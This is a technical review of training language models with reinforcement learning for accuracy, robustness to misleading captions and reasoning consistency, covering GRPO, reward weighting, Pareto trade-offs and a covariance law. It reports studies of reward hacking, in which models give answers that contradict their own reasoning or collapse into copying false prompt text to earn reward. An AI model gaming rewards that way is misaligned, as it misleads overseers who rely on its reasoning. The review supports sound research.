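# Training language models for accuracy, robustness and reasoning consistency at once

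## What are the properties, and how are they rewarded together?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and an update to the model's weights makes higher-graded responses more likely. Developers apply it to models that already write fluently, most often to improve them at mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers a program can check. Models trained this way usually write out their reasoning before their final answer, and the people overseeing them can read both.

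Overseers want at least three properties in a response. Accuracy means that the final answer is right. Robustness means that the answer stays right when the input contains misleading or altered material. Reasoning consistency means that the final answer agrees with the conclusion of the written reasoning. Accuracy alone might be enough if someone could always check it, but the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* describes outputs, such as complex code and scientific analyses, that supervisors may find too slow or too difficult to evaluate. An overseer without an answer key has to judge an answer partly by the reasoning given for it, which is little use if it supports a different answer. Robustness matters because real inputs contain mistakes, and a model that repeats whatever the prompt asserts will pass them on.

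### One question, four responses

Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take an image as well as text, in *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*. One question was how many curtains a room contained, and the right answer was two. The model concluded in its reasoning that there was one curtain, but then selected the option for two. The second row of the table shows that response, and the other three rows show invented ones.

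| Response | Answer key | Consistency check | Same question with a false caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning counts two, answer is two | Pass | Pass | Pass: still two |
| Reasoning counts one, answer is two | Pass | Fail | Unknown |
| Reasoning counts one, answer is one | Fail | Pass | Unknown |
| Reasoning counts two, answer is two, until a caption mentions one curtain | Pass | Pass | Fail: now one |

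Separating the first row from the others requires all three checks. A reader can at least find the mistake in the wrong but consistent response, because the miscount is in the text. The text of the contradictory response would lead a careful reader to reject a correct answer. The last response looks flawless in ordinary testing.

### Consistency and faithfulness

Faithfulness is a stronger property than consistency, which is a relation between two pieces of text, because it concerns what caused the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. A model could answer "two" because bedrooms in photographs often have two curtains, then write a convincing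 count that ends at two. That response would be consistent and plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement cannot determine whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not need the explanation.

Consistency and faithfulness also require different evidence. An auditor can assess consistency from a saved transcript, as Santano (2026) points out in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, but assessing faithfulness requires an experiment that changes something and observes the effect. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open models by planting a plausible but flawed argument at the start of a model's reasoning and comparing the result with the model's normal output. A pair of outputs counted as faithful only if the planted argument changed the conclusion of the reasoning or the answer, and neither output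 contained an unexplained change of position. By this test, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful, mostly because they were inconsistent. Han, Lee and Do found no statistically significant link between accuracy and faithfulness after controlling for model and task.

Under that definition, a model whose output corrects the planted flaw and returns to its original answer counts as unfaithful because it shows no causal influence, although an overseer who cares about robustness would want that behaviour. Zhao and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently, to mean agreement between reasoning and answer, and state that they do not mean the stronger property, so their results are evidence about consistency.

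### How each score works, and how it goes wrong

To reward accuracy, a program compares the final answer with an answer key or runs generated code against tests. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, distinguish false positives, which reward wrong responses, from false negatives, which reject right ones. Mathematics checkers mostly produce false negatives. For example, they may reject an answer of 0.5 when the key reads 1/2. In one audit the survey cites, four configurations of widely used checking software accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the key. Software tests tend to produce false positives by accepting faulty programs. On a multiple-choice problem such as the curtain question, which has five options, a blind guess earns full reward one time in five.

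For robustness, answers to altered prompts are graded against the same key. Zhao and colleagues either placed a false caption before the question or began the model's reasoning with a false statement, in each case pointing to a particular wrong option. To check whether unfamiliar extra text alone would lower accuracy, they also tried an uninformative caption, "This is an image," which left accuracy largely unchanged. If every caption in a test is false, a model can score well by rejecting all captions, which would be a poor strategy when most of the text it is given is accurate. Zhao and colleagues therefore mixed true captions with false ones in training.

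Consistency has no simple automatic check, so researchers use a second language model, called a judge, to compare the reasoning with the answer. The judge in the curtain study had instructions to ignore correctness, look only at the reasoning's final conclusion, and pass any response with no reasoning, so a model could score perfectly on consistency by writing none. Three judge models reached the same verdict on 89% to 94% of responses, depending on the benchmark. This agreement is limited evidence that the verdicts are right, because judges make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges together provide about two votes' worth of independent information.

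Comparison with human labels is more informative. *AutoRubric* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 verdicts, in which its judge caught over 85% of inconsistencies and over 90% of its flags were correct. Santano built a harder set of 60 labelled transcripts, many edited to contain a specific fault. On this set, 96% of the judge's flags were correct, but it caught only 71% of cases and put none of the five transcripts with self-contradictory reasoning in the right category. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) does not use a verdict. Instead, it gives part of the reasoning to other models and rewards the original model when they reach the same answer.

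### From scores to training

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$, and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Sampling from the policy several times yields different responses, each of which receives a reward $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the weights to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

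The first term is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, normally the model before this stage of training. For each response the current policy produces, we take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the reference. The penalty is the average of these logarithms, and it is zero if the two policies agree.

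The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps the model close to the reference, and its value varies widely in practice. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) reports a value of 0.04. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps. Zhao and colleagues set it to zero, and *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) describes leaving the penalty out as recent practice. When $\beta$ is zero, the objective has no term that preserves properties the reward omits.

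All of these projects used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, needed a second network of about the policy's own size to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO replaces that network with a comparison. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and gives each an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

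The update makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can usefully change these probabilities. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response receives the same advantage, whether it is part of the reasoning or the answer.

In an example group of four responses to the curtain question, two are right and get a reward of 1, and two are wrong and get 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so the right responses have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. The last two columns show the effect of adding a consistency reward of 1 or 0 to the accuracy reward.

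| Response | Accuracy reward | Consistency reward | Advantage from accuracy alone | Sum of both rewards | Advantage from the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, matching reasoning | 1 | 1 | +1 | 2 | +1.41 |
| Right, contradictory reasoning | 1 | 0 | +1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, consistent | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, contradictory | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1.41 |

Rewarding accuracy alone reinforces the contradictory response as strongly as the sound one, including the sentences that miscount the curtains. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the weak point of checkable rewards, because a checker that examines only the answer cannot distinguish a careful derivation from a lucky guess with fabricated reasoning. Training on accuracy can even erode consistency. If all four responses had been correct, every numerator in the formula would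 have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing about accuracy from the group.

The table has no column for robustness because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt, and adding a false caption to a question makes it a different prompt. Robustness is therefore trained through the choice of prompts. Zhao and colleagues gave each eligible training question a 10% chance of each of four alterations (a true or false caption, or a true or false opening to the reasoning) and a 60% chance of being left unaltered. They still rewarded correct answers on the altered prompts.

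### Adding rewards together

The usual way to train for several properties is a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_K r_K,$$

where $R$ is the total reward and each weight $w_k$ sets how much one property counts. For an early version of its model, *DeepSeek-R1*'s developer, DeepSeek-AI, added a reward for accuracy and a reward for correct formatting with equal weight. It later added the share of reasoning words in the target language, to stop the model from mixing English and Chinese. The result was easier to read and performed slightly worse.

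The weights determine how much a gain in one property counts against a loss in another. In the group above, equal weights give the same total reward to a right answer with contradictory reasoning and a wrong answer with consistent reasoning. Both have an advantage of zero, so training neither reinforces nor discourages them. Halving the weight on consistency changes the advantages to +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training again favours the right answer with contradictory reasoning, though less than the sound one.

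*On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines a policy as Pareto-optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another. The Pareto front is the set of outcomes that such policies achieve. Trade-offs between properties are unavoidable only on the front. A model below it could still improve on one property without getting worse on any other.

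Maximizing a weighted sum of the properties can miss some Pareto-optimal policies. Suppose only three policies exist: one with 90% accuracy and 40% consistency, one with 60% on both, and one with 40% accuracy and 90% consistency. All three are Pareto-optimal, but no weights select the balanced one. With equal weights it averages 60%, while each of the others averages 65%, and unequal weights raise one of the others further. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) describes weighted sums as ineffective on Pareto fronts that dip inward like this one. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) proves that the problem disappears if policies may act at random. In this example, a policy that follows each extreme half the time averages 65% on both properties, which beats the balanced policy.

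The proof is encouraging because language models sample at random, but it covers every possible random policy, and a real network reaches only some of them in a limited number of updates. Guarantees about averages are also loose, since a model can be right 65% of the time and consistent 65% of the time while as few as 30% of its responses are both.

### Four failures, and reward hacking

Training on several rewards can fail in ways that look different when each property is plotted over time. In a stall, the properties stop improving while there is still room to improve, for instance because the rewards within most groups are identical. In a slow decline, one property gradually worsens while accuracy or the total reward keeps rising. In a collapse, the model converges on a narrow behaviour that earns some reward at the expense of another property. Gupta and Joshi cite an extreme case in which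 training against a judge with a known weakness turned 94.26% of outputs into the phrase "Thought Process:". In an oscillation, properties swing repeatedly without settling. This is a particular risk when training demands a minimum score on a property and keeps adjusting that property's weight to enforce it. Measuring only before and after training cannot distinguish an oscillation from a success or a decline, because the result depends on where in the swing the run stopped.

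Reward hacking cuts across these patterns. It means raising the measured reward while the intended goal gets worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's average reward under the true goal and $J_2(\pi)$ its average under the measured stand-in, or proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

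$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

In other words, the proxy ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order. Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three equally important rooms. If the robot is rewarded only for the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both other rooms, even though cleaning two rooms is better. Rewarding it for the attic and the bedroom avoids this reversal as long as the robot cleans each room either always or never. If it can clean a room only some of the time, the reversal returns, because a robot that cleans only the attic, half the time, scores higher than one that always cleans only the kitchen.

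For language models, the relevant set is all stochastic policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over this set, a proxy is unhackable only if either the proxy or the true reward is constant, or if both rank every policy identically. Almost any practical score fails that standard. But a proxy can be hackable under this definition even if training never finds a bad policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking as optimising the proxy until the true reward falls below that of a chosen base policy, which is closer to what an overseer would notice. Under this definition, a slow decline in consistency while the score rises is reward hacking if the overseer judges that the gain in accuracy isn't worth the loss. Otherwise, the model has moved to a different trade-off.

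## What happened when all three were rewarded together?

The most direct test is the Apple study that the curtain question came from. Zhao and colleagues trained a vision-language model for accuracy alone, then added altered prompts to improve its robustness. In a separate run, they rewarded right answers only when the reasoning agreed with them. Finally, they combined the two changes. Each change largely worked on its own, but together they often made training collapse, and the resulting model copied claims from its prompt.

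### Robust models that ignored their own reasoning

Before training anything, Zhao and colleagues tested five open reasoning models that other groups had finetuned from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning. They used five sets of questions about counting objects and judging their positions. False captions and false openings to the reasoning both caused large drops in accuracy. The models that kept most of their accuracy were the most inconsistent, even on unaltered questions.

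After a false opening, a model can still reach the right answer by retracting the false claim in writing, so that its reasoning and answer agree. It can also answer correctly without retracting the claim, which is robust but inconsistent. SpaceR, one of the five models, seems to have often answered this second way. The probability it gave to the correct option on the ordinary question predicted very well whether it would still answer correctly after a false opening (0.945 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). That suggests its answers depended more on the image than on the reasoning it wrote.

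Zhao and colleagues also had the models answer without reasoning, by supplying a reasoning section that was empty and already closed. ViGoRL-Spatial became more accurate on all five tests, by 1.0 to 5.2 percentage points. The other four models gained on some tests and lost on others. Rewarding right answers does nothing to keep the written reasoning consistent with the answer when the answer does not depend on it.

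### Training for accuracy, then for robustness

Zhao and colleagues went back to Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct for their own training runs. They trained it on 32,000 spatial questions, 15,000 counting questions and, in most runs, 2,100 geometry problems. GRPO sampled eight responses to each prompt. A response had to put its reasoning and answer in separate marked sections to receive any reward. If it did, it received 1 for a right answer and 0.1 for a wrong one.

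The text model Qwen3 wrote the text for the altered prompts. It received each spatial or counting question with either the right answer or a randomly chosen wrong one, and turned that answer into a caption and two sentences that could begin someone's reasoning. A true caption gave the answer away. For a question about which way a cat is looking, it might read "This is an image where the cat is looking to the left." Each of the four alterations was used 10% of the time, so a fifth of these questions came with the right answer and a fifth with a wrong one.

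Accuracy rose over training in every run, and the geometry problems raised it further on most tests. When training included no altered prompts, accuracy still fell sharply if a caption was false. Adding altered prompts brought accuracy with false captions close to accuracy on ordinary questions, which stayed about the same. Part of the improvement came from the model's habit of describing the scene itself before answering. When a false caption put some books closer to the shelves than a lamp was, the trained model said that it needed to consider the arrangement of the scene, described the objects and correctly chose the lamp. In other cases, its description only paraphrased the false caption.

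Altered prompts helped less against false openings, although the model had seen just as many of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model is strongly inclined to continue reasoning that has already begun, but can set a caption aside as side information.

Consistency got worse, even as the model learned to resist false captions. The researchers plotted two curves for each run, one for accuracy and one for the share of responses that were both right and consistent. The gap between the curves is the share of responses whose answer is right but contradicts the reasoning. On ordinary questions, this gap generally widened as training went on, with or without altered prompts.

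Results sometimes varied more between runs that differed only in their random seed than between runs on different data, so small differences, such as the benefit of the geometry problems, may be due to chance. The decline in consistency is less likely to be due to chance because it appeared with all three data mixtures.

The other concern is the judge. Zhao and colleagues had three annotators check each of 600 responses from two of the existing models, and the judge agreed with the majority on 91.8% of them. It flagged 167 of the 175 responses that the annotators called inconsistent, but also 41 that they called consistent, so about one flag in five was wrong. A judge this strict overstates how much inconsistency there is. It would create a downward trend only if it also became stricter as the model's writing changed.

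### Paying only for answers that match the reasoning

To stop the decline, Zhao and colleagues changed the reward so that a right answer counted only if a Qwen3 judge found it consistent with the reasoning. In effect, the new reward multiplied the two scores:

$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} \times r_{\text{consistency}}.$$

Multiplying the rewards is stricter than adding them. In the earlier group of four responses to the curtain question, the response with the right answer but contradictory reasoning had an advantage of zero when the rewards were added. When they are multiplied, only the response that is both right and consistent gets any reward. Its advantage is +1.73 and the other three each get −0.58, so training now discourages the contradictory response as much as a wrong one.

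The change improved consistency. The two curves stayed close together, including on questions with false captions, and on ordinary questions the share of responses that were both right and consistent was generally higher than under the accuracy reward. Scoring the responses required calling the judge, which made training considerably more expensive.

Robustness did not improve, however. Models trained with this reward relied too heavily on misleading text. If a response repeats a false caption in its reasoning and then gives the matching answer, it is perfectly consistent but wrong. The two curves can therefore agree closely under false captions even when many answers are wrong.

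### The combined run

Zhao and colleagues report that their early attempts to add altered prompts to this reward were unstable and often ended in "generation collapse", although one change had helped robustness and the other consistency. They illustrate the collapse with two responses.

The first question asked what lay between a bowl of hummus and some chocolates. The correct answer was carrot sticks, but a false caption listed celery sticks. The model trained with altered prompts alone described the objects one by one and answered correctly. The model from the combined run copied the caption's claim as its entire reasoning and answered "celery sticks". The second question asked whether a person in a yellow hat was standing to the right of someone else, and a false opening stated that the person was. The model from the combined run added no analysis of its own and answered "right", although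 the question called for a yes or no.

These responses are evidence of collapse, not of oscillation. Zhao and colleagues describe no repeated swings between robustness and consistency. Their word "unstable" could include swings before the collapse, but showing them would require a plot of the combined run over time, which they do not provide.

Their explanation is that the consistency requirement made copying more attractive. When the caption is true, a model that copies it into both the reasoning and the answer is right and consistent every time, and earns the full reward without looking at the image. Some invented numbers show how the incentive shifts. Suppose that a model reading the image is right 70% of the time, and that its reasoning matches 80% of those right answers. It earns 0.70 on average under the accuracy reward, but only 0.56 when the answer must also be consistent. Copying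 loses nothing, because a copied claim and a copied answer always agree. (The table leaves out the small reward for format.)

| Prompt | Copying the caption | Reading the image, accuracy reward | Reading the image, consistency required |
|---|---|---|---|
| True caption | 1 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| False caption | 0 | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Copying becomes more favourable whether the caption is true or false. Its advantage over reading grows from 0.30 to 0.44 when the caption is true, and its penalty shrinks from 0.70 to 0.56 when the caption is false.

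But copying still earns less on average in this example, and a model that could tell true captions from false ones would earn more than either. The reward alone therefore does not explain why training settled on copying. Zhao and colleagues attribute the rest to the base model, which they think could not reliably tell valid context from invalid. A model without that ability rarely produces responses that follow the best strategy, so it cannot discover that strategy by sampling. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for instance by repeating the run with a stronger base model.

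They conclude that standard rewards of this kind cannot enforce robustness and consistency together unless the base model can already make this distinction. That is a broad claim to base on one seven-billion-parameter model and an unspecified number of early attempts. The problems they found in existing models also appeared in a second family, InternVL3, but they did no training on it. They tried only one proportion of altered prompts and one way of combining the scores. They did not try a smaller, separate consistency reward or the kind of consistency constraint used in Faithful GRPO.

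### Closed models had less of both problems

Zhao and colleagues do not think the conflict is inherent in the task. They ran the same tests on four closed models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro. All four lost less accuracy to misleading text than the open models did, and their answers agreed with their reasoning much more often. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the most robust.

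The closed models failed in the same ways as the open ones, though less badly, and their reasoning was more likely to acknowledge the misleading text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning often noted that a caption contradicted the image before following one or the other. Given a picture of one cat beside its reflection and a caption claiming two cats, the model recognized the reflection and answered one. Its reasoning also showed exactly why it got another question wrong. When a caption claimed there were no bananas in a picture of four, it counted four but treated the caption as a premise it was meant to accept, and answered zero.

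This comparison shows that one model can be better on both properties, but outsiders can't tell whether a joint reward was responsible. Developers of closed models disclose little about their training, and their models differ from the open ones in scale as well as method.

The tests also differed slightly between open and closed models. Zhao and colleagues could insert a false opening directly into an open model's reasoning, but had to instruct closed models to begin with it, and an instruction may be easier to resist. They also left out cases where a closed model returned no answer. They judged the reasoning that the prompt had asked for, but closed reasoning models may do further reasoning that users never see.

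### Joint rewards that worked

Three other projects combined accuracy with a second reward and reported better results. Jing, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Be Consistent! Enhancing Robust Visual Reasoning in LVLMs with Consistency Constraints*, trained vision-language models, which they call ConVLM, to give compatible answers to equivalent questions. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, and Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, trained text models to reason from supplied documents. None of the three projects tested models on false statements or measured whether the answer agreed with the reasoning's conclusion.

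The table gives their main results as percentages or on a 100-point scale. Where a project trained several models, the table shows the smaller ones or the one with the most complete comparison.

| Project and model | Measure | Before training | Accuracy reward only | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConVLM, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Both equivalent questions right | 33.2 | No such run | 64.4 |
| | Both right or both wrong | 41.9 | No such run | 69.3 |
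| FaithRL, Qwen2.5-7B | Correct responses | 67.8 | 82.8 | 82.4 |
| | Wrong or unfounded answers | 16.2 | 14.4 | 7.3 |
| GRACE, Qwen3-1.7B | Answer score, multi-document questions | 17.7 | 39.1 | 40.1 |
| | Reasoning steps supported by the text | 67.7 | 63.6 | 74.6 |

ConVLM is the closest to the Apple study in its type of model. For each of 5,000 photographs, GPT-4.1 wrote two questions with linked answers. One pair asked whether a batter had hit the ball, and whether the ball was flying towards the batter or away. The total reward was

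$$r = r_{\text{accuracy}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{agreement}},$$

where the second reward is 1 if the two answers are both right or both wrong. A right answer whose partner is wrong earns 1, and a wrong answer whose partner is also wrong earns 0.5. As in the curtain example, the weight of one half keeps accuracy ahead.

Scores also rose on V\*Bench, a separate test of visual search, from 64.4% to 80.2% for the three-billion-parameter model. The agreement reward's contribution is less clear because Jing and colleagues report no run with the accuracy reward alone on the same questions. In their nearest comparison, lowering the weight from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced the share of pairs answered correctly from 64.4% to 60.3%. Replacing the training questions with examples from another dataset reduced it to 41.7%, so the questions mattered far more than this change in weight.

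Some of the gain may also have come from learning the expected answer format. Before training, the seven-billion-parameter model got both questions right in 11.7% of spatial pairs, below the roughly 25% expected from guessing between two options each time. Jing and colleagues call their goal robustness, but they tested whether answers stay consistent when the wording changes, which is easier than resisting a false claim.

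Gui and colleagues had a different problem in view: models that guess when the documents they are given lack the answer. They removed a necessary document from some questions and counted "I don't know" as the correct response to those. The reward depends on how good the model was at the start. If it began with a share $x_0$ of correct responses and a share $y_0$ of wrong answers, a correct response earns $y_0$, declining to answer an answerable question earns 0, and a wrong answer costs $x_0$. On an answerable question, attempting an answer pays only if the chance of being right exceeds

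$$\frac{x_0}{x_0+y_0}.$$

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 59.2% of questions correctly and 16.3% incorrectly on MuSiQue, the training dataset. With those rates, it should answer only when it is at least 78% likely to be right.

FaithRL changes which parts of a response the advantage applies to, rather than adding a second reward for the reasoning. A verifier checks whether each step is supported, meaning that it relies only on the evidence needed for the question. Training then reinforces only the supported steps when the response's advantage is positive, and discourages only the unsupported steps when it is negative. Ordinary GRPO doesn't distinguish between supported and unsupported steps.

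Over training, the share of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%, but it barely changed under ordinary GRPO. Training used the same kind of check that produced this figure, so the results on other tasks are more informative. On GSM8K, school mathematics problems on which the model had not trained, a language model compared each sentence with a reference solution. Among correctly answered problems, 68.3% of steps passed, compared with 52.3% after ordinary GRPO.

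The two parts of FaithRL also interacted. Ordinary GRPO averaged 82.8% correct, the new outcome reward alone 79.8%, and the step-by-step credit alone 77.8%, but the two parts together averaged 82.4%. The Apple study found the opposite pattern, in which two changes that each helped did badly in combination. Testing each part separately would not have predicted either result. On MuSiQue itself, the joint method still did worse than ordinary GRPO, with 75.7% correct compared with 79.4%.

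Pham and colleagues used the simplest design, a reward that adds two scores with equal weights. The first measures how many words the answer shares with the correct answer. The second is the share of reasoning steps that a small trained model judges to be supported by the supplied text. An unsupported step might turn a passage's claim about "almost all" advances in genetic research into a claim about every advance. A response that lacks the required format also receives a penalty.

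Their results reproduce the Apple study's first finding in a different setting. Rewarding answers alone reduced the share of supported steps in the models with 1.7 billion and eight billion parameters, but not in the one with four billion. Adding the second reward raised both support and answer scores at all three sizes. In the four-billion-parameter model, the two versions improved together for about 400 training steps, then the answer-only version levelled off while the joint version kept improving slightly. Pham and colleagues take this to mean that the second reward still distinguished between responses when their answer scores no longer did.

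However, the judges in this evaluation were not fully independent. One of them, Qwen3.5-27B, had also helped label the examples used to train the reward model. The same pattern appeared with a second judge, from the Gemma family, but a Gemma model had helped label those examples too.

FaithRL and GRACE avoided the Apple study's shortcut partly because their documents were meant to be trusted. Copying a claim from the text usually improved both accuracy and support. Under Pham and colleagues' definition, a step is unfaithful if it contradicts the supplied text or relies on outside knowledge, even if that knowledge is correct. A model that corrected a false statement in a document would therefore lose reward. This training could make a model less robust to misleading text while improving every score that the two projects report.

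## Why can the total reward rise while one property falls?

When Zhao and colleagues rewarded accuracy alone, accuracy rose while more of the right answers contradicted their reasoning. One property can still decline when both are rewarded. In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) describe what they call cross-objective interference, in which training keeps improving the properties that are easiest to improve while others get worse. They derive a condition that predicts which properties one small update will improve and which it will worsen.

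### The covariance law

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. The covariance between the reward for one property, $r_k$, and the total reward, $R$, is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, taken over all the responses a model might currently give to a prompt. It is positive if responses with a high total reward also tend to do well on that property.

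Lu and Jiang start from an idealised update that raises the average total reward but pays a KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The best policy under this trade-off multiplies the probability of each response by $e^{\eta R}$, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one:

$$\pi^{+}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta R(x,y)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^{\eta R}]}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Under the new policy, the average reward for property $k$ is $\mathbb{E}[r_k e^{\eta R}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\eta R}]$, where both averages run over the old policy's responses. For a small step, $e^{\eta R}$ is close to $1+\eta R$, so the new average is approximately

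$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r_k]+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[r_kR]}{1+\eta\,\mathbb{E}[R]}\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}[r_k]+\eta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[r_kR]-\mathbb{E}[r_k]\,\mathbb{E}[R]\big).$$

The bracket on the right is the covariance between the property's reward and the total reward. After a small enough step, the property improves if this covariance, averaged over the training prompts, is positive, and declines if it is negative. Lu and Jiang extend this result to clipped updates of the kind GRPO uses, provided that clipping removes little of the gradient.

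The total reward itself cannot decline in this way, because its covariance with itself is its variance, which is never negative. For a weighted sum of rewards,

$$\mathrm{Var}(R)=\sum_k w_k\,\mathrm{Cov}(r_k,R).$$

One covariance on the right can be negative as long as the others outweigh it. The total reward then rises while that property falls.

The law also applies to properties that the reward leaves out. If training rewards only accuracy, consistency falls when correct answers match their reasoning less often than answers do on average.

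### A property that rises, then falls

Suppose that a share $p$ of a model's responses is right but inconsistent, a share $q$ is consistent but wrong, and the rest are neither. The total reward gives accuracy a weight of 1 and consistency a weight of 2, so the three kinds of response earn 1, 2 and 0. The average total reward is $p+2q$. Only right responses contribute to the average product of the accuracy reward and the total reward, which is therefore $p$. The covariance for accuracy is

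$$p-p\,(p+2q)=p\,(1-p-2q).$$

At $p=0.3$, this is +0.03 when $q=0.3$ and −0.03 when $q=0.4$. The idealised update passes through both points in a single run, as the middle rows of the table show.

| Right but inconsistent | Consistent but wrong | Neither | Covariance for accuracy | Average total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18.75% | 6.25% | 75% | +0.13 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | +0.03 | 0.90 |
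| 30% | 40% | 30% | −0.03 | 1.10 |
| 18.75% | 75% | 6.25% | −0.13 | 1.69 |

Right responses gain probability from responses that are neither right nor consistent, which earn nothing, and lose it to consistent but wrong ones, which earn 2. Accuracy therefore rises only while the responses that earn nothing outnumber those that earn 2. By the last row, accuracy has returned to its starting value, although the total reward has grown more than fivefold.

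Equal weights would prevent the decline here, because the covariance would become $p(1-p-q)$, which is never negative. But from the same starting point, the run would end with 75% of responses right but inconsistent and the other 25% consistent but wrong. Every response would then earn the same reward of 1, so training would stall.

The example leaves out responses that are both right and consistent. These would earn a reward of 3, so the idealised update would eventually favour them over all others. Even if one response in 100,000 were like this at the start, accuracy would still fall to about 4% before recovering. A real run with eight samples per prompt might never produce one to reinforce.

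### Changing the weights during training

In the third row of the table, lowering the weight on consistency from 2 to 1.75 would be enough to stop accuracy from falling. By the last row, it would have to be below 1.09. The main argument for adaptive weights is that a weight that suits one stage of training can be wrong at another.

Several adaptive methods use gradients. A property's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise that property's average reward fastest, and its length indicates how fast. GradNorm, designed for supervised training on several tasks, adjusts the task weights to bring these lengths closer together, while allowing longer gradients for tasks that are learning slowly. This stops a task from dominating merely because its gradient is long, but GradNorm does not check whether an update for one task harms another.

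Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, compare the gradients' directions as well. If $g_i$ is the gradient for property $i$, their method multiplies that property's weight by $\exp(\eta I_i/\mu)$ at each step and rescales the weights to sum to one, where

$$I_i = g_i\cdot\sum_k g_k$$

and $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how quickly the weights change. The score $I_i$ is high if the property has a long gradient or if learning it also helps the others. Lu, Wang and colleagues interpret a long gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn about that property.

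But $I_i$ is also, to first order, the rate at which property $i$ improves when all the gradients have equal weight. A property that the joint update harms has a negative score, so it loses weight relative to the others, although protecting it would require giving it more.

The method nevertheless did well on competition mathematics with Qwen3-8B, an open eight-billion-parameter model. Under GRPO, it averaged 83.6% accuracy and 650 tokens per response, and 98.0% of its responses passed a simple clarity test. The best fixed weights for accuracy also reached 83.6%, but with 831 tokens per response and 94.8% clarity. These figures are averages over the checkpoints on each method's Pareto front, so there may be no single model that achieved them. The method quickly lowered the weight on conciseness to about 0.2 and shifted most of the difference to accuracy, which took longer to learn.

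Their other method keeps preset weights and multiplies every reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, depending on whether the latest checkpoint extended the Pareto front. This changes the size of an update without changing the balance between properties. Under the standard GRPO formula it should have no effect, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which cancels any factor shared by every response. The gains reported under GRPO, such as a rise in accuracy from 83.2% to 85.0% in one setting, are therefore hard to attribute to the factor.

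*SAW* (2026) adapts the reward weights to the stage of training, and *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) adapts them to how close each reward is to saturation.

### A direction that helps every property

The Multiple Gradient Descent Algorithm (MGDA) looks for a single update that improves all the properties at once. It considers every weighted average of their gradients and picks the shortest. For two gradients, this means choosing a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 to minimise the length of $\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2$. Setting the derivative of the squared length to zero gives

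$$\alpha^*=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\lVert g_1-g_2\rVert^2},$$

with values below 0 or above 1 replaced by 0 or 1.

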